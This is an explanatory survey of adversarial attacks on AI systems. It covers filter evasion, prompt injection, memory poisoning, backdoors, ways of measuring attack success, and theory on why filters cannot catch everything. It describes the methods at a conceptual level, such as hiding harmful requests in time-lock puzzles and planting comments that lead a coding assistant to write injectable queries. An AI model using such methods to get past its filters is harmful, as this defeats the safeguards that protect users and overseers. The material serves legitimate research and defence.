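# Crafted inputs that make AI systems err: evaded content filters, misled classifiers and induced insecure code

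## Crafted inputs and how their success is measured

A crafted input is text, an image or other input that someone has deliberately shaped to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. The attacker changes only the input, and does not retrain the model, edit its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or break into the computer that runs it.

A crafted input may target a content filter, a classifier or a code generator. A content filter is a model or rule that decides whether someone may post material, send it to a model or see it. A spammer might evade one by rewording an advertisement until a mail filter scores it as ordinary mail. A classifier assigns each input to a category, and a few black and white stickers on a road sign can lead a vision system to misread the sign. A code generator is a language model that writes software. Suppose a stranger slips a misleading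 comment into a shared project. A programmer's coding assistant reads the comment as part of its context, which is everything a language model receives before it answers, and then writes a database query that pastes in whatever a website visitor types. The program works and the programmer notices nothing, but any visitor can now tamper with the database. This well-known flaw has its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard public list of types of software security flaw.

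In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace crafted inputs that make AI systems err to work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method for fooling neural networks. Published success rates for such attacks range from below 1% to 100%, and a good part of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count successes.

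### What counts as an evasion attack

In the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, an evasion attack targets a model already in use. The attacker alters a sample so that it still resembles the original but the model assigns it to a category of the attacker's choice, "often with only minimal perturbation" (change to the input). The taxonomy also covers untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model assigns the sample to any wrong category. It classes evasion as an integrity violation, meaning that the system keeps running but its output serves the attacker.

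This definition suits image classifiers best. A reworded spam message has to sell the same product but doesn't have to look like the original, and a code generator doesn't output a category that an attack could change. The taxonomy treats generative models, which produce text, images or code, under separate headings. A broader reading of "evasion attack" covers any attack that uses crafted inputs against a deployed model without changing its training data or parameters. Filters, classifiers and code generators face the same kind of attack only under this broader reading.

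Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters some of the examples from which a model learns, which changes the model itself. A backdoor attack combines poisoning and evasion. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs.

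Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing language-model agents, contrasts it with indirect prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the request itself is harmful, so the model only has to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user asks for something harmless, but a third party has planted instructions in a web page, e-mail or file that the model reads for the user. Refusing the task doesn't solve the problem, because the planted text is mixed in with data the model needs.

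These categories overlap with evasion. A jailbreak that gets past a separate filter also evades that filter, and the NIST taxonomy classes drawing a forbidden word in keyboard characters, so that a chatbot fails to censor it, as a text evasion attack. A planted comment that misleads a coding assistant is an indirect prompt injection if it contains instructions. If it is only a sample of bad code that the model imitates, a defence has no instruction to detect, though the resulting flaw may be identical.

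### The threat model

A success rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, controls and may do. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Sometimes the output is just the final label, without the model's confidence in it, which makes it harder to find an input that works. Researchers run white-box attacks mainly to learn the worst case. An attacker with no access to the target can still mount a transfer attack by training a substitute model, crafting inputs against it and using them on the target.

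The rules about how an input may be changed matter as much. With images, researchers often cap the size of the perturbation so that a person would still see the same picture. Text can't be changed in tiny increments, so the altered text must keep its meaning instead, and altered malware must still run. The number of queries also matters. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000, which is easy to run against a copy on the attacker's own machine but may be conspicuous to a service that monitors its accounts. The hardest opponent is the adaptive attacker, who knows of the defence or sees its responses and changes the input accordingly. NIST describes keeping security tests up to date with such attackers as a key challenge.

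The attacks also differ in who is harmed. In filter evasion, the attacker submits the input, often sees whether it got through, and can try again. The harm falls on the platform and on whoever receives the material. With a doctored road sign, the attacker alters an object and waits for someone else's camera to capture it. When a model is induced to write insecure code, the victim is the programmer, who sends the request in good faith, and the attacker may never interact with the model. Such an attacker probably gets few tries at any one victim and little feedback, but could rehearse on the same commercial assistant.

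### Success, baseline and false alarms

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked items, that meet a study's stated criterion of success:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{attempts (or attacked items) that meet the criterion}}{\text{all attempts (or all attacked items)}}$$

It needs a companion, because models also err when nobody attacks them. The baseline rate measures how often:

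$$\mathrm{Baseline}=\frac{\text{unattacked items that show the same error}}{\text{all unattacked items tested}}$$

Suppose a code generator writes a flawed function in 30 of 100 ordinary tasks and in 42 of the same 100 tasks under attack. The attack success rate is 42%, but the attack raised the rate of flawed code by only 12 percentage points from the 30% baseline. For a filter, the baseline is the share of undisguised harmful items it misses.

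A filter also has a false-positive rate, which is the price its honest users pay:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{\text{harmless items that the filter blocks}}{\text{all harmless items tested}}$$

A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 100%, so a low attack success rate alone does not show that a filter is good.

A high baseline success rate, measured without any attack, can reveal a flawed test as well as a weak model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a large comparison of jailbreaks in which 160 supposedly forbidden requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time without an attack, depending on the model. The paper checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that one was a clear breach, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed.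 Answers to permitted requests are not evidence that a model is unsafe or that an attack worked.

### Attempts, items and repeated tries

An attack's success rate can look very different when measured by attempt than when measured by model. In the public contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. However, each of the 13 models was successfully attacked at least once, so the rate by model was 100%. The rate by attempt indicates how much work an attacker must do, while the rate by model indicates whether any of the models can withstand persistent attack.

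Most jailbreak studies count items, here harmful requests. If each of $n$ items gets up to $K$ tries, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{at least one of up to }K\text{ tries on item }i\text{ succeeds}\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Anyone can raise this number by raising $K$. Chouldechova and colleagues found a well-cited paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The authors had allowed their own method 392 responses per request and the rival one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unaltered requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the comparison they had re-examined scored 88% on that model with a similar number of tries. The judges were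 not identical, so the two figures don't line up exactly, but an elaborate attack that barely beats asking again hasn't shown much.

The arithmetic behind this is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in }K\text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. An attacker who automates the process can make enough attempts to be nearly certain of success.

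Real attempts are not independent, however, and the 87% can be badly wrong. One reason is that items differ. A 2% average may mean that every item has a 2% chance, in which case 87% of them fall within 100 tries. It may also mean that 2% of the items fall every time and the rest never do, and then 100 tries still yield 2%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread between these extremes with a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and for large $N$ their model gives

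$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to non-whole numbers. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast success grows with more tries. Taking $\alpha=0.4$ and an average of 2%, the exact version of the formula gives about 52% after 100 tries, well short of 87%. The same approach let Feng and colleagues predict success at 1,000 tries from 100 tries per item with an average error below 2 percentage points, against about 12 for the simple method they compared. They also found that rankings can cross: one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on a single try and better by the fifteenth.

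Attackers also learn from their failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with an adaptive attack, in which the attacker had up to 64 attempts and could revise them in response to the agent. Against GPT-5.5, the fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks and the adaptive attack on 65.23%. At the fixed rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed on only 27%. Against Sonnet 5, the fixed injections succeeded on 2.05% of tasks and the adaptive attack on 30.66%, while 64 independent attempts would succeed on 73%. Assuming that attempts are independent can therefore understate the risk to one system and overstate it for another in the same experiment.

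Repeating an attack without learning much from earlier tries tends to succeed less often than the formula for independent tries predicts. In the tests behind *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), repeating each attack several times raised average success from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning tools. Two independent tries at 57% would give 82%, so if the testers made more than two, the attacks must have failed nearly every time on some tasks. Outside the laboratory, a provider may also suspend the account or patch the weakness, which makes later tries less likely to succeed.

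*The Great Pretender* (2026) considers both counting an item when at least one try succeeds and a stricter rule that requires all $k$ tries to succeed. For independent tries with success probability $p$, the chance of meeting the stricter rule is $p^k$, so an attack that works 90% of the time succeeds on all ten tries only 35% of the time. The looser rule suits an attacker who needs a single harmful answer, while the stricter one suits someone who needs the attack to work on demand. Neither rule accounts for variants of the attack that nobody ran. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, for two families of jailbreak, the best single configuration failed on some requests where other configurations succeeded. A defender who patches against only the best configuration may leave the model vulnerable on those requests.

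### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Anyone can check an image classifier's output against the correct label, but evaluating a language model's output requires judging whether a paragraph amounts to harmful help. Researchers usually make that judgment using a word search, a trained classifier or an LLM judge (a large language model that scores outputs).

How success is measured can decide the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests each. One attack translates the request into a language for which models have little training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases, in 94 cases according to a trained classifier, and in 4 cases (2.7%) according to an LLM judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answer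 was. When the researchers read one model's 50 final answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so the phrase search was wrong to count those as successes. The LLM judge can also be more lenient than the classifier. An attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction had a success rate of zero by the classifier and 37.3% by the judge. Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance, and they had not validated their judge against human labels.

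*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that LLM judges generally agree closely with human raters on the standard test sets used to validate them, but far less on outputs produced by attacks. It compared four LLM judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from four models under several attacks. On samples balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, the judges' accuracy was often close to 50%. One widely used judge scored 45% on unmodified requests to one model and 58% on the same kind of request to another. Agreement between judges did not guarantee accuracy, because they were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong. In one example, the attack that looked strongest became the weakest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

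A serious caveat is that the labellers saw only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excludes clear refusals, which any judge gets right, so accuracy over a full set of outputs would be higher than "coin flip" suggests. But reported success rates are made up of these flagged outputs, so the rates still seem inflated for methods that sample thousands of answers and keep the one a judge scores highest.

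Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the damage. Let $a$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected published figure is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. For example, a true positive rate of 90% with a false positive rate of 30% would give 60%, and rates of 76% and 16% would give 46%. A comparison can therefore be wrong even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems, if its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them.

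Repeated attempts make a judge's errors matter more. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently of one another, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 is 63%, and a study that stops at the first flag would then record a false success. Judges are also models that take inputs, so an attacker can target them. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that they could be manipulated, to a degree that depended heavily on the judge model and the wording of its instructions. For generated code, researchers can use static analysis, which checks code for flaws without running it. It also has false positives and misses, and the same formula applies.

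### From a model's error to actual harm

Success rates may also cover different stages of an attack. A conditional rate measures success given that the crafted input has reached the model, while an end-to-end rate covers everything from the attacker planting or sending the input to the resulting harm. Rates for different stages can differ widely even within one test. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases but carried out the attacker's goal in 17.1%.

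*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured an attack with several stages. A document tricks an assistant into storing a false memory about its user, and the assistant retrieves that memory in a later conversation and acts on it. This is called "memory poisoning", although it does not alter the training data. When the memory was successfully retrieved, the assistants took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. These rates do not include how often the false memory was stored in the first place. GPT-5.5 stored it in up to 99.8% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 15 times on a set of 200 tasks concerned with actions. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore measured each stage separately and reported the combined rates on their own.

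For insecure code, the chain extends past the model to how people build software. The probabilities below are invented only to show the multiplication, and each assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Invented probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the planted text | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The model complies and writes the flaw | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Review misses the flaw | 0.50 | 0.06 |
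| The code ships | 0.80 | 0.048 |
| An attacker can exploit the flaw in the running system | 0.25 | 0.012 |

A laboratory test that gives the planted text straight to the model and measures only its answer would report a success rate of 40%, while the end-to-end rate is 1.2%. That is a small risk for one project, but an attacker who plants the same text in 10,000 projects could expect about 120 exploitable systems. If the model would write the same flaw 10% of the time without planted text, the attack adds only 30 percentage points to that baseline at the second step, and 0.9 points end to end.

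The 0.50 has to come from attacked code rather than ordinary code, because a reviewer who catches half of all flaws may catch far fewer of those that an attacker designed to look innocent. Small errors also compound when the estimates are multiplied. If each of the five estimates is 20% too high, the product is about two and a half times the correct value.

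## Theory: why such inputs exist and what can be proved about them

Image classifiers that make few mistakes on ordinary photographs can fail on adversarial examples, which are altered copies that look the same to a person. Most of the theory of crafted inputs began with these copies, because a picture is a list of numbers and small changes to such lists are easy to reason about. The theory for text filters and code generators requires different arguments.

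### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest explanation, which starts from a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and picks a category according to whether the total is above or below a threshold. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most $e$. A change $\delta_i$ moves the score by $w_i\delta_i$, which is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $e$ and the same sign as $w_i$. The best perturbation is therefore $e\cdot\operatorname{sign}(w)$, and it moves the score by

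$$\sum_i w_i\cdot e\cdot\operatorname{sign}(w_i)=e\sum_i|w_i|$$

The cap on each change stays the same however many inputs there are, but the sum keeps growing.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker changes each number by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. If all the changes push the score the same way, it moves by $(8/255)\times150{,}528\times0.01$, or about 47. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by $(8/255)\times0.01\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.12. The attack therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size typically does.

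Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Their fast gradient sign method treats the network as linear close to a given picture:

$$\delta=e\cdot\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

Here $J$ measures the network's error, $\theta$ stands for its parameters and $y$ is the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which a small change to each input number increases the error. One network misclassified 89.4% of the crafted images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% when $e=0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits changed this much. Training the network on random noise of the same size barely helped, and error rates were still 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

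Many image networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear within each one. Taken literally, the linear explanation implies that a picture and its attacked copy share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different regions, with more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one, which refutes the literal version. The argument that small changes add up can still hold, because the network's slope can keep roughly the same direction across many regions, and the success of a one-step attack suggests that this is common. But the argument doesn't explain why training produces a slope that an attacker can use.

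### Fragile features, and errors that are just errors

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that the data reward it. They define a feature as any number $f(x)$ computed from the input. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst permitted perturbation:

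$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations. A dog's ears might pass this test. A faint texture that happens to be common in photographs of dogs might be useful but fail it, and a classifier trained only for accuracy has no reason to ignore the texture.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether the perturbations that fool a classifier contain information useful for classifying ordinary photographs. The researchers perturbed each training photograph slightly until a standard classifier gave it a wrong label, such as "cat" for a dog, and then kept that label. They trained a new classifier on these photographs, which look mislabelled to any person. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new classifier should do no better than guessing on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10,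 a collection of small photographs in ten categories, guessing would score 10% and normal training scored 95.3%. The new classifier scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7% when each category always received the same wrong label, so that the visible content misled it. The 43.7% is better evidence that the perturbations contain useful information, because with random labels the classifier can still learn a little from the visible content.

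The fragile features could also explain why transfer attacks work, since two networks trained on similar data will pick up similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images and found that the designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks transferred from the original network.

These results don't show that all crafted images work this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite a set of perturbations, built by another researcher, that neither transferred nor taught a new classifier anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of trained parameters. This gives a workable way to distinguish the two kinds of attack. An attack on fragile features should transfer and teach a new classifier something useful, while an attack on a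 bug should do neither.

Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small details that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features should count as useful and proposes a harder test, which is whether a network can learn good general representations from them alone.

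### The geometry of many dimensions

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on how a model is trained. It attributes crafted inputs to a small error rate combined with a large number of dimensions (here, the numbers that make up an input). The explanation uses concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds at least half of the space lies close to almost all the rest. The share of points farther than a distance $\varepsilon$ from the set falls exponentially as $\varepsilon$ grows, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) sets out.

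A small set can also be close to nearly all points. If data is spread evenly over a sphere in 150,528 dimensions and a classifier errs on 1% of it, the errors are farthest from everything else when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. Even then, a typical point is only about $2.33/\sqrt{150{,}528}$ of the radius, or 0.6%, from an error.

However, photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, presents the result as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical attacks by itself. Ilyas and colleagues also found evidence against a purely geometric explanation. They rebuilt a training set so that its images contained mainly the features used by a robust network, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. The number of dimensions had not changed, so it can't be the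 only cause of the vulnerability.

### Features that share space inside the network

The newest account concerns what happens inside the network. A network usually has to track more features than it has internal dimensions. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, reads scores for 1,000 categories from a layer of 512 numbers. The directions that stand for different features therefore can't all be at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. If $h$ is the state of the layer, $v_j$ the unit direction for feature $j$ and $a_j$ its true strength, the network reads off

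$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from other features. An ordinary picture activates few features, so the sum stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features, each with the sign that helps the attack, so the interference adds up as it does in the linear classifier.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks whose width they controlled. When the network had room to give each category its own direction, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In narrower networks, the perturbations found by a standard attack closely matched those the theory predicted (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random directions). Transfer of attacks between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as patterns in the training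 data forced the networks into the same internal arrangement.

The evidence from real images is more mixed. In vision transformers (a common type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual structure of attacks was 0.89 when ten categories shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. Strong weight decay, a routine training penalty on large parameters, compressed the representations of wider networks enough to raise the correlation to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but explicitly do not claim that it is necessary.

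Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, ran the test in the other direction and found that training small networks to resist attacks reduced their superposition. In a ResNet-18, attacked images activated up to 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did. But Gorton and Lewis had no way to adjust superposition in a full-sized network, so they couldn't measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

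The explanations imply different remedies. Wider layers should help if the cause is interference, cleaner data if it is fragile features, and a lower error rate if it is geometry. Wider layers worked completely in an artificial setting and cleaner data worked partly on photographs, which suggests that several causes operate at once. Fragile features and superposition both imply that similar data produce similar weaknesses, so an attacker without access to the target can develop inputs on another model that may also work on the target.

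### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If some useful features are fragile, a classifier that gives them up loses information. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this loss is unavoidable in a simple setting. In an invented example with the same structure, one strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features leans towards the correct label by 0.03 on average, with independent random variation of about 1, so on its own it is right about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 varies by only 0.01, so it is right about 99.9% of the time.

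If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06, the average of the weak features favors the wrong class by 0.03, and a classifier that relies on it falls to about 0.1% accuracy. The same shift can't flip the strong feature. The designer has to choose between a classifier with 99.9% accuracy that fails under attack and one with 90% accuracy that doesn't, however much training data is available. In a similar example in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020), the best possible classifier scores 94.4% on ordinary data, while the robust one scores 88.0% with or without an attack.

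Such examples prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they must. Ilyas and colleagues describe a closely related setting in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training produces a fragile one. People also recognise most attacked photographs correctly, so the two goals are probably compatible in principle for tiny changes to ordinary pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that robustness may still require giving up capacity, because if superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, removing it makes the network effectively smaller.

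### A guarantee that holds, within a small distance

Defenders can get a proof of robustness for individual pictures. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a second, "smoothed" classifier from any existing one. To classify a picture, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each input number is Gaussian (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$.

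If the most common answer has probability at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of the bell curve lies. The proof looks for the worst original classifier that still fits the observed $p$, which turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. After a shift of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$, this classifier still gives the original answer with probability

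$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is below $R$. Every other classifier with the same $p$ does at least as well.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $R$ is about 1.16. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over 150,528 inputs, changes each by 0.003, or about three quarters of one grey level. The perturbation in the linear example, which changes every input by eight levels, has a length of about 12.2, far outside the guarantee. A perturbation is more visible when an attacker concentrates it in a few pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a length of 1.0 is enough to change ten pixels by 80 levels each.

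The results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, show the downside of a wider guarantee. Each row uses the noise level that worked best for its distance.

| Perturbation length | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy guaranteed under any attack of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and the stated guarantee had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

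The guarantee does not carry over to changes of meaning in text. The theorem requires adding Gaussian noise to the input, which cannot be done to words directly. A developer could add the noise to the numbers that a language model uses to represent words, but distance between these representations is a poor guide to meaning. Inserting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that their result is tight, meaning that for any perturbation longer than $R$, some classifier with the same $p$ gives a different answer.

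*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes, and also notes several negative results about smoothing. A guarantee against any three single-word substitutions is conceivable, but one against every rewording that keeps the meaning would require an exact mathematical description of "keeps the meaning".

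### What a filter cannot catch

Theorists studying content filters have mostly asked whether a perfect one is possible. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give two reasons why filtering by meaning can't be complete. The first is that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as acting as malware. The theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that real computers are outside it, but cite malware detection as evidence that the practical problem is hard anyway.

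Their other argument covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, that the user may know how to undo it, and that encoding a harmful text makes it no less harmful. For any text the filter allows and any text it forbids, some reversible code turns the forbidden text into the allowed one, so a filter that checks only the output can't distinguish between them. The filter must therefore block everything to be certain of stopping harm, or else allow everything.

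That result depends on requiring certainty. Real filters act on likelihood, and most harmless-looking answers are harmless. A filter that also sees the user's request may notice the instruction to encode, although Glukhov and colleagues argue that judging complicated instructions runs into the same problem as judging programs. They add that a user can ask for innocent components in separate conversations and assemble something harmful from them. In their view, ordinary security practices remain possible: controlling access, monitoring users, or restricting the model to outputs approved in advance, though this last option would make it much less useful.

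Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, instead rely on the filter having less computing power than the model. They use time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. A harmful request is locked inside a puzzle, which is then hidden in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. A model that runs for long enough can open the puzzle and comply with the request, but a much faster filter can't detect that the puzzle is there. They prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

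The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved, and that the filter is much faster than the model and can't see its internal workings. The main limitation is that the theorem shows only that *some* such model exists, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may be contrived. It has to solve the puzzle and obey the instructions inside, which no provider would want a chatbot to do. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks later.

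The result also extends to filters on outputs. Such a filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, but the proof uses a specially constructed model and standard of harm.

A milder version of the gap arises even without cryptography. Providers want filters that use little compute, and a small filter may miss a disguised request that the large model behind it can easily interpret. The theorem doesn't rule out monitoring inside the model, filters that catch most but not all attacks, or a filter as capable as the model, though Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would trust such a capable filter more than the model.

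### Instructions and data in one stream

Planted text exploits a different weakness, the lack of an enforced boundary between instructions and outside material. An application typically joins the developer's instructions, $p$, to outside material, $d$, and gives the model the result as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as $F(p\,\|\,d)$, where $\|$ means that one string follows the other. Developers add labels to mark which part came from whom, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence. Training makes the model likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee it. A sentence in an e-mail that looks like an instruction can therefore affect the model in much the same way as a sentence from the user.

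SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor's input become part of a database command, has a similar cause but a reliable fix. Programmers set the command's structure before inserting the input, so the database can treat the input only as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix doesn't transfer to language models because natural language, unlike database commands, has no formal grammar that separates commands from values, and because developers train the models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

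*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. A different architecture might escape this limit. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidate designs, including marked regions of the context that the model can read but not obey. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), however, treats separation as an open problem, "if attainable", and calls most current methods best-effort.

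Separating instructions from data is difficult partly because users often want a model to act on instructions it finds in the data. A coding assistant that ignored every request in a bug report, for example, could not help fix the bug. Separation would also not stop attacks that use planted code samples containing no instructions. External restrictions on what a model may do, such as blocking it from sending e-mail, limit many attacks on assistants. They help less when the harm is an insecure function, because the programmer asked the model to write functions.

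### From proofs to rates

Smoothing comes closest to giving an attack success rate. In the first row of the ImageNet results, 67% of pictures are classified correctly and 49% are correct with a guarantee, so an attacker limited to changes of length 0.5 can spoil at most 18 of every 67 correct answers, or about 27%. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to that bound, and the bound doesn't apply if the attacker makes a larger change or uses a sticker. The impossibility results are less informative, because a proof that a filter must miss something is compatible with one miss in a million attempts and with one in two. The rate in practice depends on which attacks people think of, how many tries they get and how the defender responds, and none of the theorems includes these factors.

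## Laboratory experiments on image classifiers

Experiments measure how often attacks make classifiers err, which the theorems do not determine. Most experiments on image classifiers use CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, or ImageNet, usually at 224 by 224. The researcher sets a limit on the perturbation, attacks every test picture and measures the share that the classifier still gets right, called the robust accuracy.

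### Searching for the worst perturbation

The attacker wants the classifier to be as wrong as possible without breaking the limit:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\right)$$

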